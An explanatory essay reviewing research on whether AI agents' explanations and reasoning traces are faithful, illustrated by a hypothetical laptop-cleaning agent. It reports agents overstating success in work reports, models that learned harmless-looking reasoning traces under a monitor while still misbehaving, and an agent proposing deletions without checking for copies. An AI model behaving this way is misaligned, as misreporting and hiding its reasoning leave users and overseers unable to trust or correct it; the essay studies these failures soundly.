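| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness went up for all five models, but I would not put much weight on the size of the gains.

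The evaluator also scored the explanations from every round, and the AXIS figures use the round with the best combined score for correctness and user preference. A real system could not choose a round this way because it would have no expert's answer to compare with. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 10 percentage points. Without an explanation, the evaluator predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time, so several explanations, including some from AXIS, either failed to improve its accuracy or lowered it.

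Nobody knows yet how well these explanations would work for people. Claude 3.5 often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, which human readers might not want. Gyevnár and colleagues say a study with people should come next.

AXIS did worst when the true cause was a vehicle that behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. In the two scenarios with an irrational vehicle, the language models never tried a "what if" in which a driver broke the rules, apparently because they assumed that every driver follows them. In the three scenarios with hidden vehicles, for example behind a building, the models either missed the hidden vehicles' influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden, even though the prompt included a note that there might be hidden vehicles.

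### What nurses and AI experts asked for

All of these methods are meant to explain why an agent acted. Meske and colleagues think many users have a different question. They separate "How did the model arrive at this output?", which developers and auditors ask, from "Why does this make sense?", which matters to someone who has to act on the output. They call systems designed to answer the second question "Explanatory AI".

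Researchers interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, and also interviewed six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted advice that sounded like a colleague's, with concrete examples related to the patient in front of them. They asked for translation, help with wording their records, and explanations that matched their experience. They wanted only the main point on busy shifts but would put up with more detail on quiet evenings. None of the nursing staff said they wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

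The experts liked the idea of a dialogue in which someone applying for a loan could keep asking "why exactly?". But one warned that a model may embellish its answers to please the user. Another said that the risk grows as an explanation moves away from the model's raw numbers, because readers no longer know where the information comes from.

This study is weak evidence for explanations generated at the moment of action. It had twelve participants, the experts came from the researchers' own network, and some of the nursing staff's requests favor material prepared beforehand. One staff member asked for a library of videos on tasks such as applying a bandage, which someone could record and check in advance. The researchers drew up ten design principles and sketched some screens, but did not build a system or test whether it would help anyone.

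Their rules for simplifying are still useful. An explanation may leave out minor factors, but it may never give a reason that the evidence doesn't support. A system that can't verify a statement should normally withhold it or mark it as unverified. Under these rules, the laptop's agent could leave out the folder sizes it compared, but it could not say "you no longer need these videos" unless it had some evidence for that.

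Researchers have been trying to fit explanations to the reader for decades. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a prototype for medical advice that tailored its explanations to the user, based on which ideas were complex and which were important. Liu and colleagues want software to go further and keep a model of its audience, updated from the questions people ask and how deeply they follow up. In one of their examples, a security system finds that an attacker could reach confidential data through an old account. The legal department learns whether this breaks any rules, and the IT department can simulate the effects of blocking part of the network.

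This proposal has not been tested with users, and it lists many unsolved problems. One is that the memory features of current chatbots may not be able to separate what a user knows from what the user has misunderstood. In the proposal, a person or another system specifies the main claim in advance and the software adapts how it presents that claim, an approach that would suit approval prompts. An agent could be required to tell every user that a deletion is permanent, but choose its own words for a photographer or a programmer.

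### Which methods could reveal the reason

Fluent text can come from very different places, and a reader usually can't tell which.

| Method | What the explanation draws on | Could it reveal why the system acted? |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | The rule in use | Yes, but not why the rule is sound |
| Frogger rationales | What people said about their own moves | Only by coincidence |
| Surrogate model | Patterns in the agent's behaviour | Partly; a pattern may not be the cause |
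| AXIS | Simulations with something changed | Yes, for the factors it tests, if the simulator reproduces the agent's choices |
| Explanatory AI | Knowledge of the field, sometimes with a model's outputs | Only if it includes evidence about the decision |

If the agent chooses to delete old-exports because the name contains "old", a system that had learned from people's explanations would probably say that the folder is large and unused, since that is why people delete folders. A decision tree could find the real reason, but only if it had a record of many such choices and someone had included the words in folder names as an input. Even then, if folders with "old" in their names also tended to be the largest, the tree might use size instead.

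An approach like that of AXIS would rename the folder on a copy of the disk and run the agent again. If the agent then chose something else, that would suggest the name mattered, but one rerun wouldn't be enough because a language model can choose differently even when nothing has changed. Something also has to suggest testing the name. The models in AXIS did not suggest testing irrational driving, and they might not suggest testing whether one word led an agent to delete 214 videos.

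Researchers can also study the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour instead of only observing its outputs. This could in principle uncover reasons that no one thought to test, but Barez and colleagues, who describe the approach, caution that finding information in a network does not settle what one can conclude from it. For example, the word "old" could be present in the agent's internal activity without having affected its choice.

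The agent's own sentence has undergone none of these checks, which is why sceptics deny that it explains the decision at all. Running the checks takes time. Models using AXIS typically ran about five rounds before stopping, and a laptop's owner is unlikely to wait while an agent repeats its work on several copies of the disk. A developer could run such tests before release, but only on requests and folders that someone had anticipated.

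## The case that a model's account of itself is not an explanation

Suppose the laptop's owner lets the agent delete old-exports and then asks, "Why that folder?" The agent will almost certainly answer, and the answer will probably sound sensible. Sceptics think the owner has still learned nothing about why the agent chose it. Their argument runs like this:

1. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one piece of text after another.
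2. It has no record of its own workings to consult while it does so.
3. Training rewards text that people find convincing.
4. The explanation is therefore at best a justification made up afterwards.

The argument applies only to the reasons a model gives for an action. Sceptics do not object to a description of the action or its effect, which people can check without knowing how the model works.

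### From "exoplanation" to fiction

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a real explanation of a model's output has to draw on facts about the mechanism, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its internal activity. When a user asks a model to explain itself, the model runs again and writes more text. If it can't access facts about the first run, its explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the output it is supposed to explain. He considers even "rationalisation" too generous a term, since it suggests that some reflection took place.

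Sarkar illustrates the harm with the case of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was and that it appeared in legal databases. The lawyer could have checked that answer by searching the databases, but someone who asks a model why it did something has no similar source to check.

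In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the doubt to reasoning traces, which they call neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. A November 2026 version of the paper sets out four criteria for a faithful trace. Suppose the laptop's agent writes, "old-exports takes up 38 GB. Nobody has opened it this year. I'll propose deleting it."

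| Criterion | What it requires | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would change the conclusion | If the trace said "someone opened it yesterday", the agent would choose differently |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion comes from the stated steps | The agent didn't really choose the folder for the word "old" in its name |
| Completeness | The trace includes every important cause | Nothing else that mattered is missing |
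| Soundness | The steps follow good standards of reasoning | Size and disuse are decent grounds for proposing a deletion |

Soundness doesn't belong with the other three criteria. The 2026 version says that it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then describes all four criteria as jointly necessary. Treating soundness as optional makes more sense, since the word "old" would be a poor reason but a faithful one.

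Barez and colleagues mainly worry that other researchers rely on chain-of-thought traces being faithful. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% had a method or a safety argument that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. These numbers depend a good deal on how the papers are sorted. For autonomous systems, they counted 17 of 27 in the 2025 version of their paper and 14 of 37 in the later one. In both versions they would keep traces for communication, and in the later one for monitoring as well.

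*Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled "Epistemic Flaws and Fictional Explanations", goes further. It describes traces as necessarily non-causal and questions whether a machine's abstractions map onto human ones. Without such a mapping, a trace can only offer a coherent story in place of causes. If that is right, better training won't make traces faithful. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, treat faithful traces as an unsolved research problem.

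Intel researchers Watkins, Moss and Manuvinakurike began studying AI explanations while building a system to help factory technicians. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of Explanations in Agentic AI Systems* summarizes their 2025 study *Thoughts without Thinking*, which used toy assembly as a stand-in for factory work. Several agents handled each question, each passing text to the next. In one case, the system described a toy dump truck as if it had a clutch and a transmission. Models that wrote reasoning traces gave worse answers than models that didn't, and the quality of a trace was only weakly related to the quality of the answer. The researchers call the results "explanations without explainability".

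The dump truck is an odd example of that, though. The trace and the answer went wrong in the same way, as one would expect if the trace had led to the answer. The reasoning may therefore have been faithful even though it was bad.

The Intel team's comparison of agent pipelines to a game of telephone is more damaging. If each agent receives only the previous agent's text, the agent that writes the final report has no access to what happened inside the agent that made the decision. The same applies when a second model writes the reasoning summary. In these cases the sceptics' claim about missing records is true.

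### What the model has to go on

A model does produce its account of itself by predicting text, but that alone doesn't show the account is wrong. A model also predicts text when it multiplies 17 by 24, and it can still get 408. Whether a model can describe its reasons correctly depends on what information goes into the prediction, and so mostly on whether the model has any record of its workings.

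The agent has something like a record of its choice. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every word passes through many layers of computation, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. When the model writes its next word, it uses both the earlier words and the numbers computed from them. So when the agent writes "I chose old-exports because", the numbers it computed while choosing the folder are still available. If the owner asks the next day, the same model can compute them again from the same conversation, as long as nobody has removed the relevant part.

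Sarkar concluded that a model cannot explain itself if it cannot access this information, but models generally can. *Latent Introspection* (2026) even reports that models can detect a concept that researchers earlier planted in the models' internal activity.

However, a model may have information about how it reached an answer without reporting it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The explanation left out the lookup, even though the same network had produced both.

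*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people, who may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the process. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), some researchers set a stricter test and want evidence of privileged access before they call a report introspection.

The premise should therefore be that a model has a partial record of its workings, but nothing guarantees that its explanation uses that record. This justifies distrusting the explanation but does not show that self-explanation is impossible.

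Even a model that could read its own state perfectly would have trouble describing it in a sentence. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model finding the square root of 144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run through a method for square roots and match the question to similar ones from training. A written explanation usually describes only one of these processes. They note that the evidence for such parallel processing comes mostly from smaller models, but they expect the problem to persist in larger ones because the basic design is the same.

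Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any account of a parallel process in ordinary sentences must leave things out. They have a point, but some omissions matter more than others. "It was the largest folder" is a fair summary if the agent chose old-exports mainly for its size and slightly for its name, but it is misleading if the name decided the choice, even though the folder is the largest.

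### Reasons written before the decision

According to Sarkar, it makes no difference whether a user asks for an answer and an explanation together or one after the other. That seems right for Sarkar's example, "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer." A model would normally name Paris first, so the explanation would come too late to affect the answer.

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer and takes the trace as input when it continues. If the agent writes "Downloads contains tax documents, so I'll leave it alone" and then proposes deleting old-exports, that sentence may have helped cause the proposal. A report written after the deletion can't have caused it, although the report might affect what the agent does next.

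The owner reads the text in an approval prompt before the deletion, but the model may have written it after choosing the folder. In that case, the text can still influence the owner's decision but not the agent's choice.

A trace that could have caused the answer may still have had little effect on it. In the square-root example, researchers can delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still answers 12. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the reasoning barely reduced performance. It also cites a paper in whose title Subbarao Kambhampati's research group urges colleagues to stop anthropomorphizing this text as thinking.

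Extra text can also help a model for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning, so text that contributes to an answer does not necessarily explain it. In some experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, models solved problems they had previously failed once they could first produce a row of meaningless dots.

How much a trace contributes to a model's answer seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the problem. On a hard problem, the model may need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer, which makes the trace part of the computation. On an easy problem, it can answer without the trace, so the trace may contribute little. Picking a folder to delete is probably easy for a current agent, so its trace deserves more suspicion than the trace behind the twenty-line photo script. The workshop paper's claim that traces are necessarily non-causal is hard to reconcile with the difficult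 cases. But the owner can't tell from reading a trace how much of it the model needed.

### What training rewards

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why models' accounts of themselves sound so good: developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and models tend to agree with or flatter the people they talk to. Several studies the paper cites found that a model's explanation often persuaded people even when the model's answer was wrong.

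A convincing explanation can also be true. If the people who rate a model's replies mark down the mistakes they notice, training will also favour accuracy, at least on matters they can check. A rater can count the 214 files but can't see whether the agent picked the folder for its size or its name. Ratings therefore do least to make a model's account of its reasons accurate, and those reasons are also what users are least able to check.

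The premise about training has much less force for reasoning traces if the developer rewards the model for solving the problem and ignores how the trace reads. It regains that force if the developer grades the trace. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. A user generally can't tell whether a particular model was trained this way.

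### Explanations to act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues consider self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very useful. They propose also judging self-explanations by "actionability", meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and take suitable action. They suggest three uses.

- A model could put the results of a more faithful but more technical method into plain language for non-experts.
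- It could give a decision-maker arguments to weigh. A doctor might see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and then make the diagnosis personally.
- Several models could argue different sides of a question for a group that has to decide it.

Under the second idea, the agent on the laptop might write, "Deleting old-exports would free 38 GB, and nobody has opened it this year. But the deletion is permanent, and I haven't checked for copies." The owner can judge these points without believing that any of them led the agent to pick the folder.

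Sarkar thinks exoplanations can promote critical thinking and, like Meske and colleagues, that users usually care more about whether they can rely on an output than about how the model reached it. Sarkar proposes that a model asked to explain itself should first say "I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour" and then offer arguments for and against its answer. That disclaimer would be a static annotation, with the usual weakness of looking the same above good and bad arguments.

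A false reason can mislead even when it is useful. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation helps the doctor verify this diagnosis but hides the copying, which might produce a wrong diagnosis for the next patient.

Something similar could happen on the laptop. Suppose the agent says it chose `old-exports` because nobody had opened the folder this year. Nobody had, but the agent actually chose it because its name contains "old". The owner checks the date, approves the deletion, is happy with the result, and concludes that the agent leaves recently used folders alone. A week later, the agent proposes deleting `old-family-photos`, which the owner opened the day before, and the owner approves without looking closely.

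Herrewijnen and colleagues accept the objection. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability is "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". This is in tension with their claim that questionably faithful explanations can be highly actionable. The best way to reconcile the two claims is to distinguish between uses of the explanation. A user deciding whether to delete a folder needs the facts about the folder to be true, while a user predicting what the agent will do next time also needs the stated reason to be true.

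The proposal is also untested. The researchers suggest experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, measuring accuracy, time and harmful overrides. These experiments would need to cover several decisions per person to detect a case like the second deletion on the laptop.

### Stockings, detergent and a messy crib

People also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they did things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects many examples and adds new ones.

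In one study, 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings had the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorizing the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said "Tide", students said that it was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember nearly all of the pairs.

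Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing the actual causes. Their best evidence is a study in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted much the same effect as the others reported, so the readers' reports seem to have contained nothing an outsider couldn't have guessed.

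There is a parallel in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which finds that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well.

On this theory, people can be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If models work similarly, their explanations will be most accurate when the cause is one anyone would expect, such as a folder's size, and will fail when it is an odd one, such as the word "old". The owner most needs an explanation when the cause is odd.

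These studies can't show how often people are wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had largely chosen situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were generally no better than the participants' reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's accounts of how they had made choices with computational models of those choices, and concluded that the results challenge the view that people lack insight into how they choose.

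*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that interpreters of the stockings study have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper could know they were comparing the stockings for quality without knowing that the stockings' position had biased the comparison. This may defend human introspection, but it would be little help to the laptop's owner, who needs to know what biased the agent's choice.

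Timing also matters when people explain themselves. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can give informative reports of what they are attending to if they speak while they work. Thinking aloud is like a reasoning trace in that both are produced during the task, unlike an explanation written afterwards, but the two may have little else in common. The human studies show that people can give fluent, sensible reasons for what they did without knowing the cause. Those studies can't establish how often language models do the same, because models work differently and learned to give reasons from text that people wrote.

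Barez and colleagues defend demanding faithful explanations from models, which some people consider unfair because humans don't give them. They offer three reasons. First, in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, while users often take a model's trace at face value. Second, a developer can train a model, even by accident, in a way that separates what it thinks from what it says, and people don't normally receive such training. Third, researchers can look inside a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

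The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the same paper says that current tools for looking inside models don't scale to the most advanced ones and can be hard even for experts to interpret. The first reason is easier to act on, because an agent's log can take the place of the documents, at least for claims about what the agent opened, measured and deleted.

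## The case for building explanations from the record

After the deletion, the laptop's owner could read the agent's final report or its log. In the report, the agent wrote, "I freed 38 GB by removing videos you no longer need." This is easy to read, but the agent could have written it whatever it had done. The log shows that the agent measured 61 folders, listed the contents of one and deleted that folder. It is accurate about the steps it records, but few owners would read through 61 measurements.

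The fourth view is that a language model should write the explanation, because sentences are easier to read than logs, but should base it on the log rather than on the agent's own account of what it did. How much this would help depends on how unreliable agents' accounts are.

### What agents put in their reports

Most of the evidence comes from programming. For their September 2026 study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. The 5,851 sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. The researchers sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command, to compare the three as sequences.

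Omission is the share of the log that the report doesn't refer to:

omission = 1 − (log entries that match a claim in the report) / (all log entries)

Recoverability is how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, and the researchers compared this list with the log. They scored the match with F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of actions in the log that the model listed.

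The "repair" index shows whether a report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. For a report R, a plan P and a log L:

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

Here |R| is the number of steps in the report, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan. The researchers compared this index with divergence, 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|, which is the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in order.

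Suppose the laptop's agent plans to measure the folders (read), look for backups in the owner's cloud account (network) and delete a folder (run a command). It actually measures the folders (read), lists the contents of one (read) and deletes it (run a command). Then it reports, "I measured your folders, confirmed the backup and deleted the old videos." Two of the three log entries match a claim, so omission is 1/3. Divergence is also 1/3, because the agent skipped one of its three planned steps. The report matches all three steps in the plan but only two in the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

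In the real sessions, mean omission was 0.906, so reports included about one action in eleven. Mean recoverability was 0.202, or about a fifth of the log. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code as in other sessions. Median repair was exactly zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. However, they tended to lean towards it more as the work departed from it, with a correlation of 0.55 between repair and divergence.

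I would discount that correlation somewhat, because the definitions guarantee part of it. Repair can be positive only if the agent departed from its plan. If the agent carries out the whole plan in order, every step that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The researchers showed that the lengths of the three sequences don't explain the correlation, but this problem remains. They could measure how much of the effect is real by swapping reports between sessions and recalculating the index.

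The researchers also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported, but their measure was unreliable. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. A human coder who checked 99 of these verdicts agreed with the model only 56% of the time (κ = 0.185, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). The model judged 67% of the claims supported, while the coder judged 36% supported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from their estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. Their method of extracting plans passed a similar check.

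### Is leaving things out a fault?

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I modified 39 files" would count as a reference to one edit. A report with four claims could therefore cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or about 7%.

Recoverability has the same problem, so both measures mainly show that reports are short. A reader who lists four of 59 actions and gets all four right scores only 0.13, and the actual median was 0.14.

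*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a summary can safely omit. Two people went through the records of 96 web tasks done by agents and marked the steps someone would need to check the agent's answer. They marked 297 of 1,177 steps, or 25%. The rest included scrolling, loading home pages and failed attempts. By that standard, a report could leave out three quarters of the log without loss. But these tasks were much shorter than the coding sessions, and the steps needed to check an answer may differ from those needed to find out what an agent changed.

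Which actions a report omits matters more than how many. The laptop's agent can leave out all 61 measurements, but it has to mention the deletion. In the coding sessions, only 1,148 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The share of those calls that appear in reports would measure harmful omission much better. A report could mention every one of them and still score above 0.9 on omission as the researchers defined it.

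### Claims that the log does not support

False claims are a clearer fault. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took another sample from SWE-chat and used human checkers, whereas the earlier study had used a model. One researcher compared each of 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. They call such claims unfaithful, but they tested trace-faithfulness specifically.

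To see what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had taken back or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent ran 225 tests successfully, sent its work to the wrong place and reported "Done." Another called a service "deployed and healthy" based on a check of the previous version. The tests and the check were real, but they didn't establish what the agents claimed. The sample probably overrepresents the kinds of errors that users notice.

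Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they are some reason for users to check claims of completion more carefully.

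Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. A vague report such as "I made some changes to your files" is hard to get wrong. They suggest testing a scoring system on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, to see whether it gives the accurate one the highest score.

They also built a detector that uses their list of common errors to check a report against the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model to find any. About 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. So a model with access to the log can find many of an agent's false claims, especially when it is given a list of common errors.

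### Writing the explanation from the log

A checker of this kind still starts from the agent's report. If the agent never mentions copies of the videos, there is no claim about copies to check. Vineis and colleagues, a group at Sapienza University of Rome, start from the user's request instead. Their method, also from September 2026, has six steps:

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations. It keeps what the agent sent to a tool separate from what the tool returned.
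2. The method splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check independently.
3. For each step in the log, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and which ones the evidence supported. It has to point to the log entries that justify each proposal.
4. Ordinary code discards any proposal that points to a missing entry or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional further check asks whether the content of the entry really implies that the requirement is met.
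5. Code compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and labels each requirement. The result is a structured report of the whole run.
6. A language model turns the structured report into a sentence or two about each step and a short summary. It receives only the structured report and has instructions to add nothing.

A language model therefore does the reading in step 3 and the writing in step 6, but code assigns the labels. The code uses the answers to three yes-or-no questions about each requirement: whether the agent's next action shows that it treats the requirement as settled (β), whether anything the agent wrote supports it (ε-int), and whether anything a tool returned supports it (ε-ext). Each of the eight possible combinations of answers has its own label.

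Suppose the laptop's owner had typed, "Free up some disk space, but only delete videos I have copies of." One requirement is then that copies of the videos exist somewhere else. This is how it could receive each label:

| β | ε-int | ε-ext | Label | What happened on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | A listing of the external drive shows the copies, the agent notes this, and it asks to delete |
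| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | The agent writes that copies exist, without looking, and asks to delete |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | The listing shows the copies and the agent asks to delete without comment |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | The agent has no evidence of copies and has not asked to delete |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent has no evidence of copies but asks to delete |
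| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent writes that copies exist, then goes to look for them |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | The listing shows the copies, but the agent keeps searching |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | The listing shows the copies and the agent notes this, but it keeps searching |

The first four labels mean that the agent's behaviour matches the evidence, and the last four mean that it doesn't.

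In the original story, the requirement starts as a Genuine Gap, which isn't a concern because the agent hasn't acted on it. Once the agent asks to delete the folder, the label changes to Ungrounded. The model that writes explanations can then generate one for the owner: "The agent asked to delete these videos without checking that you have copies."

This is probably the most useful sentence to show the owner. A plain summary of the log would probably omit it because it describes something the agent did not do.

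But the labels can count an agent's own unchecked claim as evidence. If the agent writes "you have copies of all these videos on your external drive" without ever looking at the drive, the label improves from Ungrounded to Self Grounded, and the behaviour now counts as matching the evidence. This might be fine for a sum that the agent can work out for itself, but an interface should treat Self Grounded as a warning when the claim is about the owner's drive.

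The labels can also be unfair to careful agents. An agent that writes "I think there are copies on the external drive" and then checks could get the label Missed Internal Evidence, even though the owner would want it to check.

The biggest gap is in the list of requirements. The owner's original request was "free up some disk space", which doesn't mention copies. In their experiments, Vineis and colleagues derived the whole list from the user's request before looking at what the agent did. If the list doesn't mention copies, the method has nothing to label, and the explanation may leave out what the owner needed to know. The method allows requirements to be added during a run. For agents that can delete things, a designer could also add some permanently, such as "the user can recover anything the agent deletes". That would restore some of the advantages of a static annotation, because someone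 could review those requirements in advance.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a related tool that links each of an agent's conclusions to the actions, files and checks behind it. The paper notes that ordinary software extracts the records, so they don't depend on a language model, but a model interprets how they fit together. The same is true of the Sapienza method. An explanation can cite a real log entry and still be wrong about what it shows, so readers should be able to open the entry.

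### How well the method worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from agents that answered questions with tools such as web search, a calculator and a PDF reader. The traces covered two sets of questions and three kinds of agent. For 32 of the traces, covering 12 questions, a person read the original log and filled in the structured report.

The researchers scored each generated report by how many of the requirements in the hand-made version it got right:

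fidelity = (requirements that the generated report got right, over all steps) / (requirements in the human report, over all steps)

Under this strict standard, a requirement counted as wrong if the report missed a change in its status, mislabeled it or cited the wrong evidence.

The method scored 0.816. The same language model scored 0.061 when it was given the trace and asked to fill in the whole structured report at once.

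That enormous gap exaggerates the difference in what a user would read. The model had to complete a complicated form for every step, and one wrong entry lost it the credit for a requirement. When the researchers turned these poor reports into ordinary prose, human evaluators judged 27 of the 31 explanations at least partly faithful to the trace. The score of 0.061 mostly shows that a fairly small model can't fill in this form in one go.

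The more relevant comparison is with a model that reads the log and explains it in ordinary language, as a developer might ask it to do. Human evaluators judged 12 of 26 such explanations (46%) unfaithful to the log, compared with none of the 32 from the full method. They also rated the overall quality of 97% of the full method's explanations positively, compared with 31% of the direct ones. So giving a model the log is not enough to make its explanation faithful. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking the contents before the model writes anything.

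The method's fidelity was lowest, at 0.644, on a set of traces that contained mostly the agent's own reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools. This fits the idea that the method works best with an independent record, although that agent may have differed in other ways.

These results rest on only 12 questions. All the tasks involved finding answers, so no agent deleted a file or sent an email. The human evaluators rated the explanations but didn't have to make decisions with them, so we don't know whether the laptop's owner would make a better decision after reading one.

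The researchers tried to compensate for the small sample by using another language model to judge the larger set. The model rated overall quality far more leniently than people did. Of 23 direct explanations that both rated, the model rated 83% positively, while people rated only 22% positively. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that direct explanations were good enough.

The judge was stricter about faithfulness. It compared each explanation with the method's own structured report and rejected 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful. It also rejected about half of the explanations based on the one-step reports, most of which people had accepted. Using the method's structured report as the reference probably favours the method's explanations, which were generated from it.

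*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives one reason model judges can be lenient. Five models read customer-service conversations and tried to tell real successes from an agent's false claims of success. None did much better than guessing, even with the full specification of the task. They tended to believe agents that ended with confident statements, such as saying they had "successfully" updated a booking.

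Another approach is to show people the evidence instead of describing it. HANSEL, whose developers counted the necessary steps in web tasks, reopens the pages an agent relied on, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant parts. Someone looking for a flat can then see if the agent searched in the wrong place. In a study with 14 participants, people who checked an answer correctly did so faster and with less effort when they had HANSEL. On the laptop, the equivalent would be a button that opens the listing of the external drive, or a note that no such listing exists.

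### Scores for features and traces of actions

Before agents became common, researchers often explained a model's decisions with feature attribution. Methods such as SHAP and LIME give each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. If a model classifies a job advert as an IT job, the word "software" might get a high score.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with diagnosis from traces. They began with job adverts, where attribution worked well for a simple model. When they altered the adverts slightly, the ranking of important words stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.86), compared with a correlation of 0.61 for a small neural network.

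The researchers then studied agents, including one that handled 50 customer-service tasks for an airline. A language model read the trace of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem. The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the state of the task, such as which booking the agent was changing. The model flagged this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The claim that the problem cuts the chance of success by 49% is based on these two rates.

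The numbers behind this are small and slightly inconsistent. The percentages imply 10 flags in 19 failed runs and 6 in 31 successful ones, but elsewhere the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes. The researchers acknowledge that the results are mainly correlational. Incorrect use of tools was more common in successful runs, so a flag doesn't necessarily identify what made a run fail.

To combine the two approaches, the researchers used the six flags as inputs to a simple model that predicted success, then applied SHAP to that model. SHAP's ranking of the flags was sensible and showed which problems mattered most across all the runs, but it did not show where a particular run had gone wrong. A trace can show this, for example that the agent changed the wrong booking at step nine.

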